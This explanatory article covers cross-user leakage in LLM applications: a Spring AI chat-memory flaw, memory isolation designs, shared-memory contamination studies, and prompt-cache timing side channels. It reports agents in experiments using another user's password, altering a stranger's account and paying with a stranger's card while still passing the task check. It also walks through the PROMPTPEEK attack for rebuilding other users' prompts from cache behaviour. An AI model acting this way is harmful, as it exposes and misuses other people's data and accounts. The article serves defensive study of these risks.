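In Spring AI, a component called a memory advisor adds earlier messages to each prompt. It looks them up by a conversation identifier and saves the new question and answer under the same identifier. If the developer supplied no identifier, the advisor used a built-in constant, whose value was "default" according to Spring's *Upgrade Notes*.

Suppose a company builds an assistant for its staff and the developer leaves the identifier out. Ana writes, "I have an interview with a competitor on Thursday. What should I prepare?" The advisor finds no history under "default", the model answers, and the advisor saves both messages there. Then Ben asks, "What do I need for Thursday?" The advisor looks up "default" again and adds Ana's question and the answer to the prompt before Ben's question. Nothing in the prompt shows that two people wrote it, so the model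 may well tell Ben how to prepare for the interview with the competitor, which reveals Ana's secret and gives him a wrong answer.

| Request | Before the fix, no identifier | After the fix, no identifier | After the fix, one identifier per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's first question | Finds an empty history | Error | Finds an empty history |
| Ben's question | Finds Ana's messages | Error | Finds an empty history |
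| Ana's second question | Finds her messages and Ben's | Error | Finds only her own messages |

The built-in memory keeps the latest 20 messages by default, according to Spring's *Chat Memory*. Each exchange adds two messages, so Ana's question would be included in the next ten requests, no matter who sent them. On a busy service, her question would drop out of memory within seconds, and her assistant would lose track of her conversation. A developer testing the assistant alone would notice nothing wrong, because all the messages under "default" would be the developer's own. Spring AI also has an advisor that searches old messages by similarity, which could bring back Ana's question much later.

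The flaw affects Spring AI 1.0 before 1.0.7 and 1.1 before 1.1.6. GitLab's *CVE-2026-41712* (2026) also lists the 2.0 previews before 2.0.0-M6 and classifies the flaw as incorrect default permissions.

The severity rating is 7.5 out of 10, or "high". The breakdown in OSV's *CVE-2026-41712* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, assumes an attacker who works over the network and needs neither an account nor any action by the victim. It rates the loss of confidentiality as high and the effect on data integrity as none. The integrity rating looks too low, because Ben's messages also enter Ana's history, so he could write "always recommend the most expensive supplier" and change the answers she gets. Applications that always passed a separate identifier for each conversation were never exposed.

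### Why the fix stops the program

In the fixed versions, the advisor raises an error if the identifier is missing. Spring also removed the constant, so code that refers to it no longer compiles.

The library could have filled in an identifier instead, but each option has a drawback. A new random identifier for every request would prevent the leak, but the assistant would forget everything, and the developer might look for the cause in the wrong place. Using the login name would merge all of Ana's conversations, and guests have no login name. An error, by contrast, appears on the first request, even when the developer is the only user. Spring AI Community's *Migration Guide* describes the same change in a related library, which had used one default session for all requests, "silently merging conversation history from different users or threads".

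However, an application that never passed an identifier stops working after the upgrade until someone changes its code, even if it has only one user and the default did no harm. Some developers may delay the upgrade for that reason, leaving their users exposed for longer.

The new check only confirms that an identifier is present. A developer can still pass "default" in every call, which merges histories as before. Upgrading also doesn't separate old messages. If an application stored them in a database under "default", there may be no record of who wrote which, and deleting them is probably safest.

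### Who owns a conversation

Spring AI is one of many libraries that leave the identifier to the developer. *LLMMarshal* (Ridley, 2026), a Brown University thesis, attributes this to flexibility, because applications need different things from a conversation. A shop lets guests chat without logging in, a therapy service may want the history to stay on the user's own device, and a design tool may put several people in one conversation. The libraries therefore supply the storage and leave the developer to decide who owns a conversation and how long it lasts.

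Developers often get this wrong. In LangChain, a widely used library, conversations with the same identifier, called thread_id, share one history. Ridley found an example in BloomERP, a program for managing a company's customers, products and orders. Its code gives every chat request the thread_id "abc123", below a comment saying that this should be investigated in the future.

BloomERP doesn't leak, because it creates a new, empty memory for every request and fills it from its own records. This is wasteful, but a developer who kept one memory for all requests to save time, or moved it to a database, would merge every employee's conversations. Ridley notes that it isn't clear whether BloomERP's developers understood this or were lucky.

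Ridley's proposal, LLMMarshal, is a layer between the application and a library such as LangChain. It takes the user's identity from the login session, creates a unique identifier for each conversation, and keeps a table of which users belong to each conversation. Before it calls the model, it checks that the current user belongs to the conversation. If a developer mistakenly passes Ana's conversation identifier with every request, LLMMarshal refuses Ben's requests. Spring's fix would accept them because they include an identifier.

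The developer still has to describe each conversation with settings such as where its history is stored, how widely its memories may be shared and whether it is a group. These settings and the user's login status allow 192 combinations, which eight rules reduce to 40. One rule bars a group conversation from drawing on memories of its members' private conversations, since the model might repeat to the group something Ana said in private. The list of members is also permanent, so adding someone means starting a new conversation, and the newcomer can't read what the others wrote for a smaller audience.

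Ridley tested the design by moving BloomERP to LLMMarshal, which took 107 new lines of code and made 355 old ones unnecessary. Response times stayed similar over ten runs, but the model ran without a GPU and was slow enough to hide small delays. LLMMarshal writes to the database three times when the model uses a tool, compared with once in the original, and Ridley acknowledges that this could matter on faster hardware or under heavier load. Ridley reports no attempt to break the isolation, so the only evidence for it is the design and the port. The prototype works only with LangChain and Django, a Python framework for websites.

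### Searching everyone's notes at once

An application finds persistent memories by similarity, not by a conversation identifier. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) summarises MemLeak, a set of experiments in which Mudgal and colleagues tested this kind of search with synthetic users. They traced leaks to a pooled store whose search returned another user's notes. Any one of three measures could block the leak: a separate store for each user, a filter on the notes' recorded owner, or an ownership check on the search results.

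*Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) tested an agent on 115 customer-service tasks from a simulated shop, with notes from 910 earlier sessions. In 86 of the tasks, the five best matches from a search of those notes included another customer's record. This did no measurable harm. The agent did about equally well with no memory, with pooled notes and with notes separated by owner, and it opened another customer's data in one task under each condition. The paper warns against concluding that such memory is safe. A customer whose record appears in a stranger's prompt has lost some privacy, even if the agent never uses the record.

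*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested boundaries inside a single organisation's account. Search returned a forbidden record in 43.9 per cent of 164 attempts and missed the right record in 4 of 28 permitted attempts. Requests by record identifier, made with a key valid for the whole organisation, returned every record. The paper describes this as expected, because the key carried that authority. Such a key therefore can't keep Ana's records from Ben if they work for the same company.

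### Filtering before or after the search

Whether a filter works well depends on when the application applies it. Suppose a store describes each text with two numbers instead of the hundreds that real systems use. Ben asks how he is getting to Lisbon, and his question has the position (8, 6). The distance to a note at (*x*, *y*) is

√((*x* − 8)² + (*y* − 6)²)

and a smaller distance means a closer match.

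| Owner | Note | Position | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Interview in Lisbon on Friday | (8, 7) | 1.0 |
| Ana | Lisbon hotel near the interview | (7, 5) | 1.4 |
| Carla | Lisbon conference in May | (10, 6) | 2.0 |
| Ben | Taking the train to Lisbon | (8, 3) | 3.0 |
| Ben | Prefers an aisle seat | (4, 3) | 5.0 |
| Carla | Order new office chairs | (0, 0) | 10.0 |

The application requests the three closest notes. Without a filter, it gets two of Ana's and one of Carla's, and Ben's prompt contains Ana's interview. If it filters by owner after the search, it discards all three, so the assistant can't tell Ben about his train. If it filters before the search, the search covers only Ben's two notes and returns both.

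When an application filters notes by owner after the search, fetching more notes helps, but in a large store the application may have to fetch a great many. Suppose Ben owns one note in a thousand and his notes are no more likely than anyone else's to match his question. The chance that none of the 20 closest notes are his is 0.999²⁰, or about 98 per cent. To get three of his notes on average, the application would have to fetch 3,000.

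Filtering afterwards therefore keeps Ana's notes secret but still lets them affect Ben, because they push his own out of the results. This violates noninterference but satisfies what Lin and colleagues call principal-scoped retrieval, the rule that a search may return only notes that the person asking is allowed to see. Because an empty result always meets that rule, they also require a system to do useful work that depends on memory, and to score better on it than it does with memory switched off.

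Filtering first may also slow the search or miss some of Ben's notes if they are few and scattered among millions. Large indexes usually save time by following links between similar notes instead of comparing the question with every note, and most of those links would lead to other people's notes.

### What each barrier misses

*Isolated but Exposed* (2026) describes how Mem0, a memory system for AI agents, keeps all users' memories in the same physical storage and separates them by filtering on labels for the user, agent, session and application. *AIM* (2026) proposes a similar design, in which each record has an owner and is either private or public. Everyone can read a public record, but only the user who created it can change or delete it. One shared index is cheaper to run than thousands of small ones, and it suits offices that deliberately share some memory.

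But developers have to apply the filter everywhere. *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval* (2026) tested AgentMemory, which failed to keep users apart. According to a later bug report, AgentMemory's shared search function did not filter by agent label. Giving each user a separate store avoids this mistake, because Ben's store contains none of Ana's notes. The service can also encrypt each store with its own key. However, separate stores require it to maintain an index for every user, even those who have saved only three notes.

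The third barrier is a check on notes that the search has already returned, like the one OpenAI added to its cache in 2023. *Authorization Before Context* (2026) proposes checking the assembled text before the model produces any output, but makes no claims about the delay this adds. Such a check can catch a forgotten filter if every route to the model passes through it. Used alone, though, it could leave Ben with no notes at all, just as filtering after the search can.

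| Fault | Separate stores | Filter before the search | Check after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search function lacks the filter | No leak | Leak | No leak |
| The application searches with Ana's user ID for Ben | Leak | Leak | No leak if the check takes Ben's ID from his login |
| The assistant saved Ana's secret as Ben's note | Leak | Leak | Leak |

Showing the model the owner's name is a poor substitute for any of these barriers. *Whose Credential Is It?* also tested agents whose memory contained account records. A DeepSeek model completed 30 of 35 tasks with no memory, 11 with plain records in memory, and 20 when each record was tagged with its owner. Anthropic's Sonnet completed 19, 2 and 3 under the same conditions. A written caution helped both models more than the tags did, but neither matched its no-memory score.

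### A record saved under the wrong owner

All three barriers rely on the label attached to each record. In the Spring AI flaw, every record had the same label, so filtering by conversation identifier would have let every message through. A subtler mistake can occur when an assistant itself decides what to remember.

*Who Remembers What?* (2026) tests for this by placing each simulated user's private facts in ordinary-looking project files, such as a half-completed loan application called form.txt. The agent may open these files while working on something else. The test records whether a private fact reaches the program that writes memories, the user's own store, or another user's store. People differ in what they consider private, so the privacy labels come from individual users' survey answers, and the same kind of fact may be private for Ana but not for Ben.

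Suppose the assistant is working for Ben in a folder he shares with Ana. It opens her loan application and saves "needs a loan of €20,000" in Ben's memory. Every later search correctly returns the note to Ben, because it is stored as his. The service therefore has to prevent the error before it saves the note. Lin and colleagues call for every new memory to have an authenticated source and to pass an authorisation check. Here, the check has to cover which document the sentence came from as well as who is logged in, because the login only shows that the assistant is working for Ben.

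Summaries make ownership harder to record. If the assistant combines one of Ana's notes with one of Ben's, neither name alone is the right label for the summary. Lin and colleagues propose that the service check every note behind a summary before releasing it, which requires having kept a list of those notes.

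## Shared workplace agents: one user's convention changes another's answer

Ana, Ben and Carla use the same AI agent to query their hospital's patient database. Ana asks it to count last year's patients. The agent takes "last year" to mean the previous calendar year and correctly answers 0. Ben asks the same question but adds that he means the past 12 months, and the agent correctly answers 2. It then saves his question and its solution in the team's shared memory. When Carla asks for last year's patients without adding anything, the agent finds Ben's entry, applies his definition and answers 2. Carla meant the calendar year, and she can't tell from the answer that the agent counted a different period.

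*No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives this example, with unnamed users, of what it calls unintentional cross-user contamination. Information that was right for one user harms another user's result because the agent reuses it where it doesn't apply. In earlier studies of shared memory, such as MINJA and MURMUR, an attacker planted the misleading information. Here, Ben did nothing wrong, and the access rules worked as intended, since the team had chosen to share its memory. Filtering memories by owner would have protected Carla, but also hidden everything useful her colleagues had taught the agent.

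Commercial products already spread working methods between colleagues. Slack, the workplace messaging service, announced in June 2026 that its assistant now learns from what a whole team does. It also described a sales engineer who shared a procedure for logging customer calls; within three weeks, 466 colleagues were using it. Slack mentions no contamination, and those colleagues had chosen to use the procedure, whereas Carla didn't know that Ben's entry existed.

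### Writing, reading and answering

Yang and colleagues describe a shared agent with three operations. After user *u* makes request *x* and the agent gives answer *y* and takes actions *a*, the agent writes to the shared memory *S*:

S_new = W(S, *u*, *x*, *y*, *a*)

When the next user *v* makes request *x′*, the agent reads the part of the memory that seems relevant:

*z* = R(S_new, *v*, *x′*)

It then produces an answer and actions from the request and what it has read:

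(*y′*, *a′*) = f(*v*, *x′*, *z*)

In the hospital example, W saved Ben's definition without recording that it applied only to his question. R selected the entry because the two questions were similar, and f applied the definition as a general rule. Ding and colleagues list "scope non-expansion" among the rules that should always hold for persistent memory, meaning that a record must not apply more widely than it did at first.

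The researchers test for contamination by running Carla's request twice, once with Ben's entry in the memory and once without it. They count a case as contamination if the entry makes the outcome worse. This resembles the test for noninterference, but it also requires harm, because a shared memory is meant to let one user's work improve another's answers.

They distinguish three types of contamination:

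- **Semantic:** the agent adopts someone's meaning for a word or name. In one test, a user agreed that the channel #general was only for official announcements. Another user then asked the agent to post a survey in the channel with the most members, which was #general, and it posted the survey in #random.
- **Transformation:** the agent adopts someone's way of processing or presenting a result. One user wanted hospital visits reported only as "zero" or "nonzero". Another asked how many visits a patient had made and got "nonzero" when the answer was 1.
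- **Procedural:** the agent adopts someone's working method. One user ranked medical procedures by the number of different patients who had them. Another wanted to rank them by how often they took place, and got the first user's ranking.

The types overlap, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Counting each patient once is a method, but it is also a definition of "frequent".

### How often the agent reused a convention

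The researchers tested two agents with different kinds of shared memory. The first, EHRAgent, answers questions about medical records by writing code. Its memory stores each earlier question with background knowledge and the code that answered it. For a new question, the agent uses the four most similar entries as examples. The researchers ran it on MIMIC-III and eICU, two research databases of intensive-care records. The second agent worked in a simulated Slack workspace, where it could see every user's earlier conversations. Both ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

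The team wrote 34 conventions by hand, 11 for MIMIC-III, 14 for eICU and 9 for Slack. Each was reasonable for the user who introduced it. The team paired each convention with up to three later tasks on a related subject, kept only tasks that the agent completed correctly without the convention, and ran each pair three times. The conventions contaminated 59.6 per cent of runs on MIMIC-III, 70.7 per cent on eICU and 57.4 per cent on Slack.

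These rates do not estimate how many answers go wrong in a real office. The researchers designed the conventions to conflict with the later tasks, and they made sure that EHRAgent would find them. Its memory held four starting entries plus the new one, and it retrieved four of the five, always including the closest match. For an office, the share of contaminated answers is

P(a conflicting convention is in the prompt) × P(the agent follows it, given that it is there)

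The experiments roughly measure how often an agent follows a conflicting convention once a question brings it up. If one question in a hundred brought one up and the agent followed it 60 per cent of the time, 0.6 per cent of answers would be wrong. The share of questions that bring one up could grow as a team's memory fills with conventions, though a larger memory may also contain more entries without them.

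Adding a fifth entry also pushed one of the four starting examples out of the prompt, so some of the failures on the medical databases may have come from losing a helpful example. A control run with a harmless fifth entry would separate this effect from the effect of the added entry's content.

The rates also weight every kind of harm equally, so an unwanted "Action item:" line at the end of a summary counts as much as a wrong number of patients.

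Users may find the errors hard to notice. On eICU, 98 per cent of the failures were wrong answers that looked normal. On MIMIC-III the figure was 59 per cent, and in the other failures the agent gave no answer, so the user could at least tell that something had gone wrong. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to MIMIC-III's more complicated structure, which makes code with the wrong convention more likely to crash.

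### Cleaning an entry before saving it

To fix this, the researchers propose write-time sanitisation, in which a language model rewrites each entry before the agent saves it. The model keeps the basic task and removes instructions about meaning, format or method that are specific to one user. If it can't separate the two, the agent saves nothing. Ben's question would become a plain request to count last year's patients.

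The table gives the percentage of contaminated runs before and after the researchers added this step:

| Type | MIMIC-III | eICU | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 59 → 28 | 89 → 63 | 83 → 0 |
| Transformation | 69 → 47 | 67 → 7 | 20 → 7 |
| Procedural | 44 → 41 | 64 → 50 | 67 → 7 |
| All | 60 → 41 | 71 → 33 | 57 → 6 |

Rewriting worked well on Slack because the shared memory there contained only conversation. Once the rewriting model had deleted the sentence containing a convention, the agent had little left to copy. EHRAgent's entries also contained code, and the convention often remained in the code.

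In one case, a user asked for the size of the change in a patient's breathing rate between the first and last measurements, regardless of direction. The agent wrote code that subtracted the lowest value from the highest. The rewriting model removed the words about the size of the change but left the code as it was. A later user asked for the signed change, which was −1, and the agent copied the code and answered 26. The code would have misled the first user too, since the size of a change of −1 is 1. The shared memory therefore spread both a convention and an ordinary programming mistake.

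Cleaning only the text can remove a useful warning. Ben's original entry includes the phrase "past 12 months", which Carla's question lacks, so a model could detect the difference. After cleaning, the two questions look the same, but the code still counts 12 months. Contamination fell overall on both databases, so the cleaning evidently helped more often than it hurt.

Yang and colleagues argue that procedural conventions are the hardest to remove because they shape the whole program, whereas a rounding rule may be a single function call. The evidence for this is weak. Their example of counting different patients is one expression in the database query, which a program could find and change. The tests on MIMIC-III included only three procedural conventions and therefore at most 27 runs, so the fall from 44 to 41 per cent is about one run.

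A more thorough fix, which Yang and colleagues suggest for later work, would be to save only the cleaned question and have the agent write new code each time. The agent would then lose its worked examples, which seem to matter most when the code is difficult. On MIMIC-III, more than half of the questions require at least three joins (operations that combine tables), and the researchers think this is why the agent copied stored code more often there.

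Sanitisation also discards conventions that the whole team wants. If everyone at the hospital uses "last year" to mean the past 12 months, the rewriting model should keep the rule, but its instructions are to remove local definitions. Its input is a single conversation, which doesn't show who else follows the rule.

### Sharing methods without preferences

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) divide the memory differently in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*. Their system, ShareMem, shares experience (procedures that worked) between users but takes preferences only from the current user. A shared entry may tell the agent to check which drink options a customer likes, but the agent must get the answer from that customer's own memory. In the hospital, a shared entry could tell the agent to find out what the user means by "last year" before counting. The agent would then search only Carla's preferences,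 not Ben's.

ShareMem builds its shared entries in two stages. A language model first adds lessons from a user's work to that user's own experience store, replacing personal details with labelled blanks. It then decides whether the changes belong in the shared store, where it can merge them with similar entries. During a task, the agent receives up to five experience entries in total from the two stores. It can search for preferences as often as needed, but the surrounding software fixes the user ID, so the agent cannot request another user's preferences.

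The researchers compared ShareMem with an otherwise similar system that kept all experience private, using four models:

| Test | Measure | Gain from sharing, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web, navigating websites | Correct steps | 2.4 to 4.1 |
| VitaBench 2.0, ordering and booking services | Tasks completed | 1.3 to 2.5 |
| MemoryCode, following a user's coding rules | Average score | 0.2 to 2.9 |

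These gains are modest and depend on what the user's own agent already knows. On Mind2Web, one model gained 4.1 points from sharing when users had no experience with the website, 1.3 points when they had experience with it for about half of the tasks, and nothing when they had it for nearly all of them. Poor examples also reduced the benefit. Replacing human demonstrations with the agent's own attempts, including failed ones, lowered ShareMem's score by 5.9 points and the private system's by 1.5.

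The most useful comparison for contamination is SHARE-ALL, a version that also showed the agent other users' preferences. It labelled each preference with its source, told the agent to treat the current user's preferences as authoritative, and reserved at least seven of the ten places for the current user's preferences where enough were available. SHARE-ALL still averaged lower than ShareMem for every model on both tests that involved preferences. With Google's Gemma on MemoryCode, it scored 50.1, compared with 57.6 for ShareMem and 56.9 for a system that had only the current user's preferences and no shared experience.

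Hu and colleagues then examined SHARE-ALL's failures. In one, a customer's memory specified extra ice in a milk tea, but the agent ordered it hot because another customer had, and attributed the choice to the first customer's past preference. In another, the agent had to end its function names in "_y" but wrote "fn_gcd_chx" because a different user wanted "chx" in every name.

The audit confirmed this kind of misuse in 235 of 6,809 failures on VitaBench and 166 of 4,904 on MemoryCode, or about 3.4 per cent of each. These percentages are not comparable with the 57 to 71 per cent that Yang and colleagues found, because they cover only failed tasks in which the agent had seen other users' preferences, and nobody designed those preferences to conflict. The audit also counted a case only if a language model confirmed it three times, and the researchers did not measure how many cases the model's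 first screening had missed. Even so, the results show that models released in 2025 and 2026 sometimes apply another user's preference despite a label and an explicit instruction.

ShareMem prevents direct access to another user's preferences, but it relies on a language model to recognise them. A naming rule is fairly obviously a preference, but "Count each patient once" looks like a method, so the model might save it as shared experience and pass it on to everyone. The model that cleans entries in write-time sanitisation has to make much the same judgement. None of the three benchmarks tests ShareMem on such a hidden counting rule.

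### Who may read an entry and where it applies

Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Memory*, attach access rights to each entry. Their system has private and shared memories and serves users through several specialised agents, each with its own databases and tools. An entry permanently records who contributed it, when, which agents produced it and which resources they used. When agent *a* serves user *u* at time *t*, it may read entry *m* only if

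A(*m*) ⊆ A(*u*, *t*) and R(*m*) ⊆ R(*a*, *t*)

A(*m*) is the set of agents that helped create the entry, and A(*u*, *t*) is the set the user may currently use. R(*m*) is the set of resources behind the entry, and R(*a*, *t*) is the set the agent may currently use. The sign ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second.

Suppose a reporting agent created Ben's entry from the patient database. Carla is allowed to use the reporting agent, and the agent is allowed to read the database, so the entry passes both checks. If Carla moves to another department and loses access to the agent, she can no longer read the entry either.

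Sharing here saves agents from repeating each other's searches. In a test with 2,556 questions about news articles, five users shared everything. When half of the questions overlapped between users, the agents made up to 61 per cent fewer calls to their databases than with separate memories, and accuracy stayed above 90 per cent. In another test, the researchers granted and withdrew permissions over time, and the agents used only the resources each user was allowed at the time. All the users were simulated, and Rezazadeh and colleagues warn that the language models inside the system may still occasionally break its rules.

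Access rights can keep Ben's private notes from Carla, but they don't address her wrong count, because she is allowed to read the entry and the error is that his definition doesn't apply to her question. A model can also redact or rewrite entries before the system shares them, though a rewritten entry can retain a convention, as EHRAgent's code did. Tighter access rules also have drawbacks. *GateMem* (2026), a benchmark with 91 long conversations among several people, found a consistent tension between giving useful answers, respecting access limits and forgetting what users had asked to delete.

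*Who Remembers What?* separates permission from relevance explicitly. For each entry *e*, it requires

Aud(*e*) ⊆ G(*e*) ∩ D(*e*)

Aud(*e*) is the set of combinations of users and agents that may read the entry. G(*e*) contains the combinations for which the entry is valid, and D(*e*) contains those that can see it without exposing anyone's private information. The audience must lie within G(*e*) to avoid contamination and within D(*e*) to avoid leakage. Ben's definition might reveal nothing private to the rest of the hospital but still be valid only for Ben.

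The paper's system, MIXUA, assigns each memory entry to one user with one agent, one user with all agents, one agent with all users, or everyone. It also stores the situation in which the entry applies. The researchers tested it with five simulated users and seven agents. Each user stated document preferences, such as the date format, only in the first of three rounds. The agents later followed 80 to 90 per cent of these preferences with MIXUA's four main versions, but 11 per cent with a single memory shared by everyone, which was no better than having no memory.

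The same experiment suggests that completely separating memories limits how much they help agents complete tasks. Giving each combination of user and agent its own memory raised the share of tasks completed by 4.3 percentage points over no memory, while MIXUA raised it by 13 to 16. However, MIXUA cost roughly four to eleven times as much to run as an agent with no memory, and 0.9 to 4.8 per cent of checks found one user's preference in another user's memory.

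MIXUA has no category for a team. If the billing department counts "last year" as the past 12 months, the system has to save the rule either for Ben alone, in which case his colleagues must each repeat it, or for everyone, in which case it affects Carla. The paper leaves groups to future work because a system would first have to find out which groups exist and who belongs to them.

### Naming the owner in the text

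A simpler measure is to write the owner's name into each entry. *Whose Credential Is It?* tested this with passwords, for which the harm is easier to measure than with conventions. The researchers used AppWorld, a simulated set of apps with 99 users, and followed each password through three events. The agent sees another user's password, uses it, and changes that user's account. In this environment, the probability of harm is

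P(harm) = P(sees it) × P(uses it, given that it sees it) × P(changes the account, given that it uses it)

An agent with a shared memory of 763 past logins saw someone else's password for 84.7 per cent of the apps it needed. Yet a DeepSeek model never used another person's password in 60 runs where the notes described earlier tasks, and did so in only 3 of 60 runs where the notes presented the passwords as facts about the current user.

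The researchers then created a much riskier situation. They removed the user's own password for one app and put another user's in its place, with no owner's name, under a heading that told the agent it could log in directly. Seven models used the wrong password in 28 to 33 of 35 runs each. For the DeepSeek model, the figures were

1 × 31/35 × 10/31 = 10/35 ≈ 0.29

so it changed a stranger's account in 29 per cent of runs. When the user's own password was also in the memory, the number of runs with misuse fell from 31 to 1. Like the hand-made conventions, this situation shows what can happen in a bad case and says little about how often such cases arise.

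Checking only whether the agent completed its task would have missed some of the harm. Across three of the models, 29 runs passed AppWorld's official test even though the agent had used another person's account. In one of those runs, the agent bought the right earbuds but paid with a stranger's saved card.

The researchers also compared notes such as "Earlier session: logged into Gmail" with notes that began "Earlier session for Norman". Naming the owner reduced misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 paired runs. The name's position seemed to matter. For Anthropic's Sonnet, a tag at the end of each line, as in the study's other test of owner labels, reduced misuse only from 31 to 28 of 35 runs, while a field at the start of the line reduced it to 3. The two forms also differed in wording, so position may not explain the whole difference. A general instruction to use only the current user's passwords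 was less effective than the field at the start, leaving 25 runs with misuse.

When the memory held only the correct passwords, each model completed three to five fewer tasks with notes that named the owner, apparently because the narrative style made it trust the stored passwords less. When the researchers falsely named the current user as the owner, misuse returned in 13 of 35 runs for DeepSeek and 19 of 35 for Sonnet. The counts were 32 and 30 when the false name was in a field at the start of the line. The service should therefore take the name from the login, as with user IDs.

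A convention such as Ben's definition of "last year" is harder to label than Norman's password, because the password is wrong for everyone else while the definition may be right for many of the hospital's staff. Starting the entry with "For Ben's billing report" would at least give the agent a reason to ask Carla which period she means. The password experiments don't show whether the agent would ask, and SHARE-ALL's agents sometimes followed another user's preference even when the label named its source.

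## Shared prompt caches: inferring another user's text from response times

A shared prompt cache can let Ben infer what Ana wrote, because the system responds faster to text that someone has recently sent. Unlike in the earlier cases, none of Ana's text or rules enters Ben's prompt or appears on his screen. This is called a timing side channel because the information comes from how long a response takes.

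### Why a repeated text is faster

In prefix caching, the label of each block (16 tokens in vLLM) is a hash, a short code computed from the content that in practice differs whenever the content differs. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, writes the labels as a chain:

h_0 = H(first block)

h_j = H(h_(j−1), next block)

H is the hash function. Each label depends on the one before it, so two prompts have the same label for their tenth block only if their first 160 tokens are identical. The server reuses stored vectors up to the first label it can't find and computes the rest. The formula doesn't include the user's identity, so a text gets the same labels whether Ana or Ben sends it.

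Suppose a server needs 20 milliseconds for any request, plus 0.1 milliseconds for each token it has to compute. Ana sends a confidential memo of 960 tokens and a question about it. Ben has a document that may be a copy of the memo, and wants to know whether anyone is working with it. He sends it with a 40-token question of his own:

| What happened earlier | Tokens computed for Ben | Time to first token |
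|---|---|---|
| Nobody sent the memo | 1,000 | 120 ms |
| Ana sent the same memo | 40 | 24 ms |
| Ana's memo differs from Ben's at token 500 | 504 | 70 ms |

In the last row, the first 31 blocks match and the server computes the rest, even if every later word is the same.

Addagada measured a similar gap on one NVIDIA A100 processor. With a shared opening of 2,119 tokens, the first token of the answer took 149.6 milliseconds without the cache and 32.8 with it. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) found that the gap grows with the length of the shared text and the size of the model, and that it disappears on a busy server, where requests wait longer than the time the cache saves.

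Ben learns from a fast answer that someone sent the text, but not who sent it. A fast answer can still expose a person if the text identifies one. Addagada's example is a bank's assistant that puts every request into the same form, "Show transactions for account <n> in <month>". Guessing an arbitrary block of 16 tokens would require searching about 10⁸³ possibilities, but someone who knows the form has to search at most 10⁸ eight-digit account numbers. Checking one particular number takes a single request. Larger blocks therefore protect free text much better than they protect forms.

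### PROMPTPEEK: rebuilding a prompt on a test server

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Asked*, went further and reconstructed whole prompts. Their attack, PROMPTPEEK, relies on the order of replies rather than their precise timing. They tested it on SGLang, an open-source program for running models, which by default first serves the waiting request whose opening matches the most cached text. The attacker sends several guesses at another user's prompt, and if one matches by one token more than the rest, its reply comes back early. The attacker keeps that token and guesses the next, using a second language model to suggest likely words.

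PROMPTPEEK's average success rate was 99 per cent when the attacker knew the prompt's template and wanted the details a user had filled in. It was 98 per cent when the attacker knew the details and wanted the template, and 95 per cent when the attacker had no prior knowledge. These rates count partly recovered prompts as successes. With no prior knowledge, PROMPTPEEK completely recovered 1,075 of 1,333 prompts, or 81 per cent. Of these prompts, 180 came from a prompt marketplace and contained odd symbols and typing errors, and PROMPTPEEK completely recovered only 56 of them.

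An attacker with prior knowledge needed far fewer guesses. Recovering the gender, age, weight and height in a fitness form took 60 guesses. Whole prompts took 1,500 to 4,800 guesses on average, depending on the type of prompt, and a single rare word could take thousands. These counts exclude the filler requests that the attack also needs.

The test conditions favoured the attacker, who knew the server's rules, could send as many requests as needed, and guessed with the same model as the server. The server used one processor, so every guess reached the right cache. The attack worked well with up to 200 simulated users, who together sent less than one request a second. With more users, new requests increasingly pushed the victim's vectors out of memory before the attack had finished. PROMPTPEEK shows that a shared cache can reveal a full prompt. Wu and colleagues did not test a public cloud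 service, where a guess may reach a different processor from the victim's prompt, so their results do not show that the attack would have worked on a commercial service.

### The audit of commercial services

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 commercial providers in September and October 2024. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 letters, chosen at random so that no stranger could have sent the same text. A second account then sent a prompt with the same first 95 per cent, and the researchers compared its response time with that of entirely new prompts. For each test they collected 250 response times of each kind, and they inferred caching only if chance would produce such a difference less than once in 100 million tests.

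"Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs" detected caching at eight providers. Seven of them shared a cache between unrelated customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, the shared cache was for an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers for searching. OpenAI's chat model and Anthropic's Claude shared caches only within a customer's organisation, as both companies had documented.

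A provider could have a cache that the timing test did not detect. DeepSeek reported cached tokens in its replies, but Gu and colleagues found no measurable difference in its response times. They used the token counts to confirm that DeepSeek kept its users' caches separate.

The researchers controlled both accounts, so the audit showed that information could leak between customers, but not that anyone's prompt had been stolen. They could not extract unknown prompts in practice. They could not reliably detect one additional cached token, and repeating a guess helped little because the first attempt had already cached it. After they reported their results, at least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or documenting it. OpenAI fixed the problem in its search model before the paper appeared.

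According to provider documents consulted in August 2026 for *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI separates caches by organisation, while Anthropic separates them by workspace, a subdivision of an organisation. Anthropic's finer separation applies only when customers use its own interface. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, its caches are separated by organisation. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) reports that Fireworks, one of the seven providers in the audit, now cites timing attacks as a reason for separating caches.

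### Resellers that merge their customers

Many customers reach these models through a relay, a company or program that forwards their requests to the provider. Ana and Ben may have separate accounts with the relay, but if it forwards both their requests under its own account, the provider treats them as one customer and lets them share a cache.

Sun and colleagues tested for this without measuring time, because providers report how many tokens of a prompt came from the cache. In each test, a first customer sent a long random text, a second customer sent the same text, the first repeated it, and the second sent something unrelated. With OpenAI's models, the four counts were

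0, 1408, 1408, 0

If the relay had kept the customers apart, the counts would have been 0, 0, 1408, 0, so the nonzero second count shows the leak. The third count confirms that the text was still in the cache, and the final zero shows that the service doesn't report cached tokens for every long prompt.

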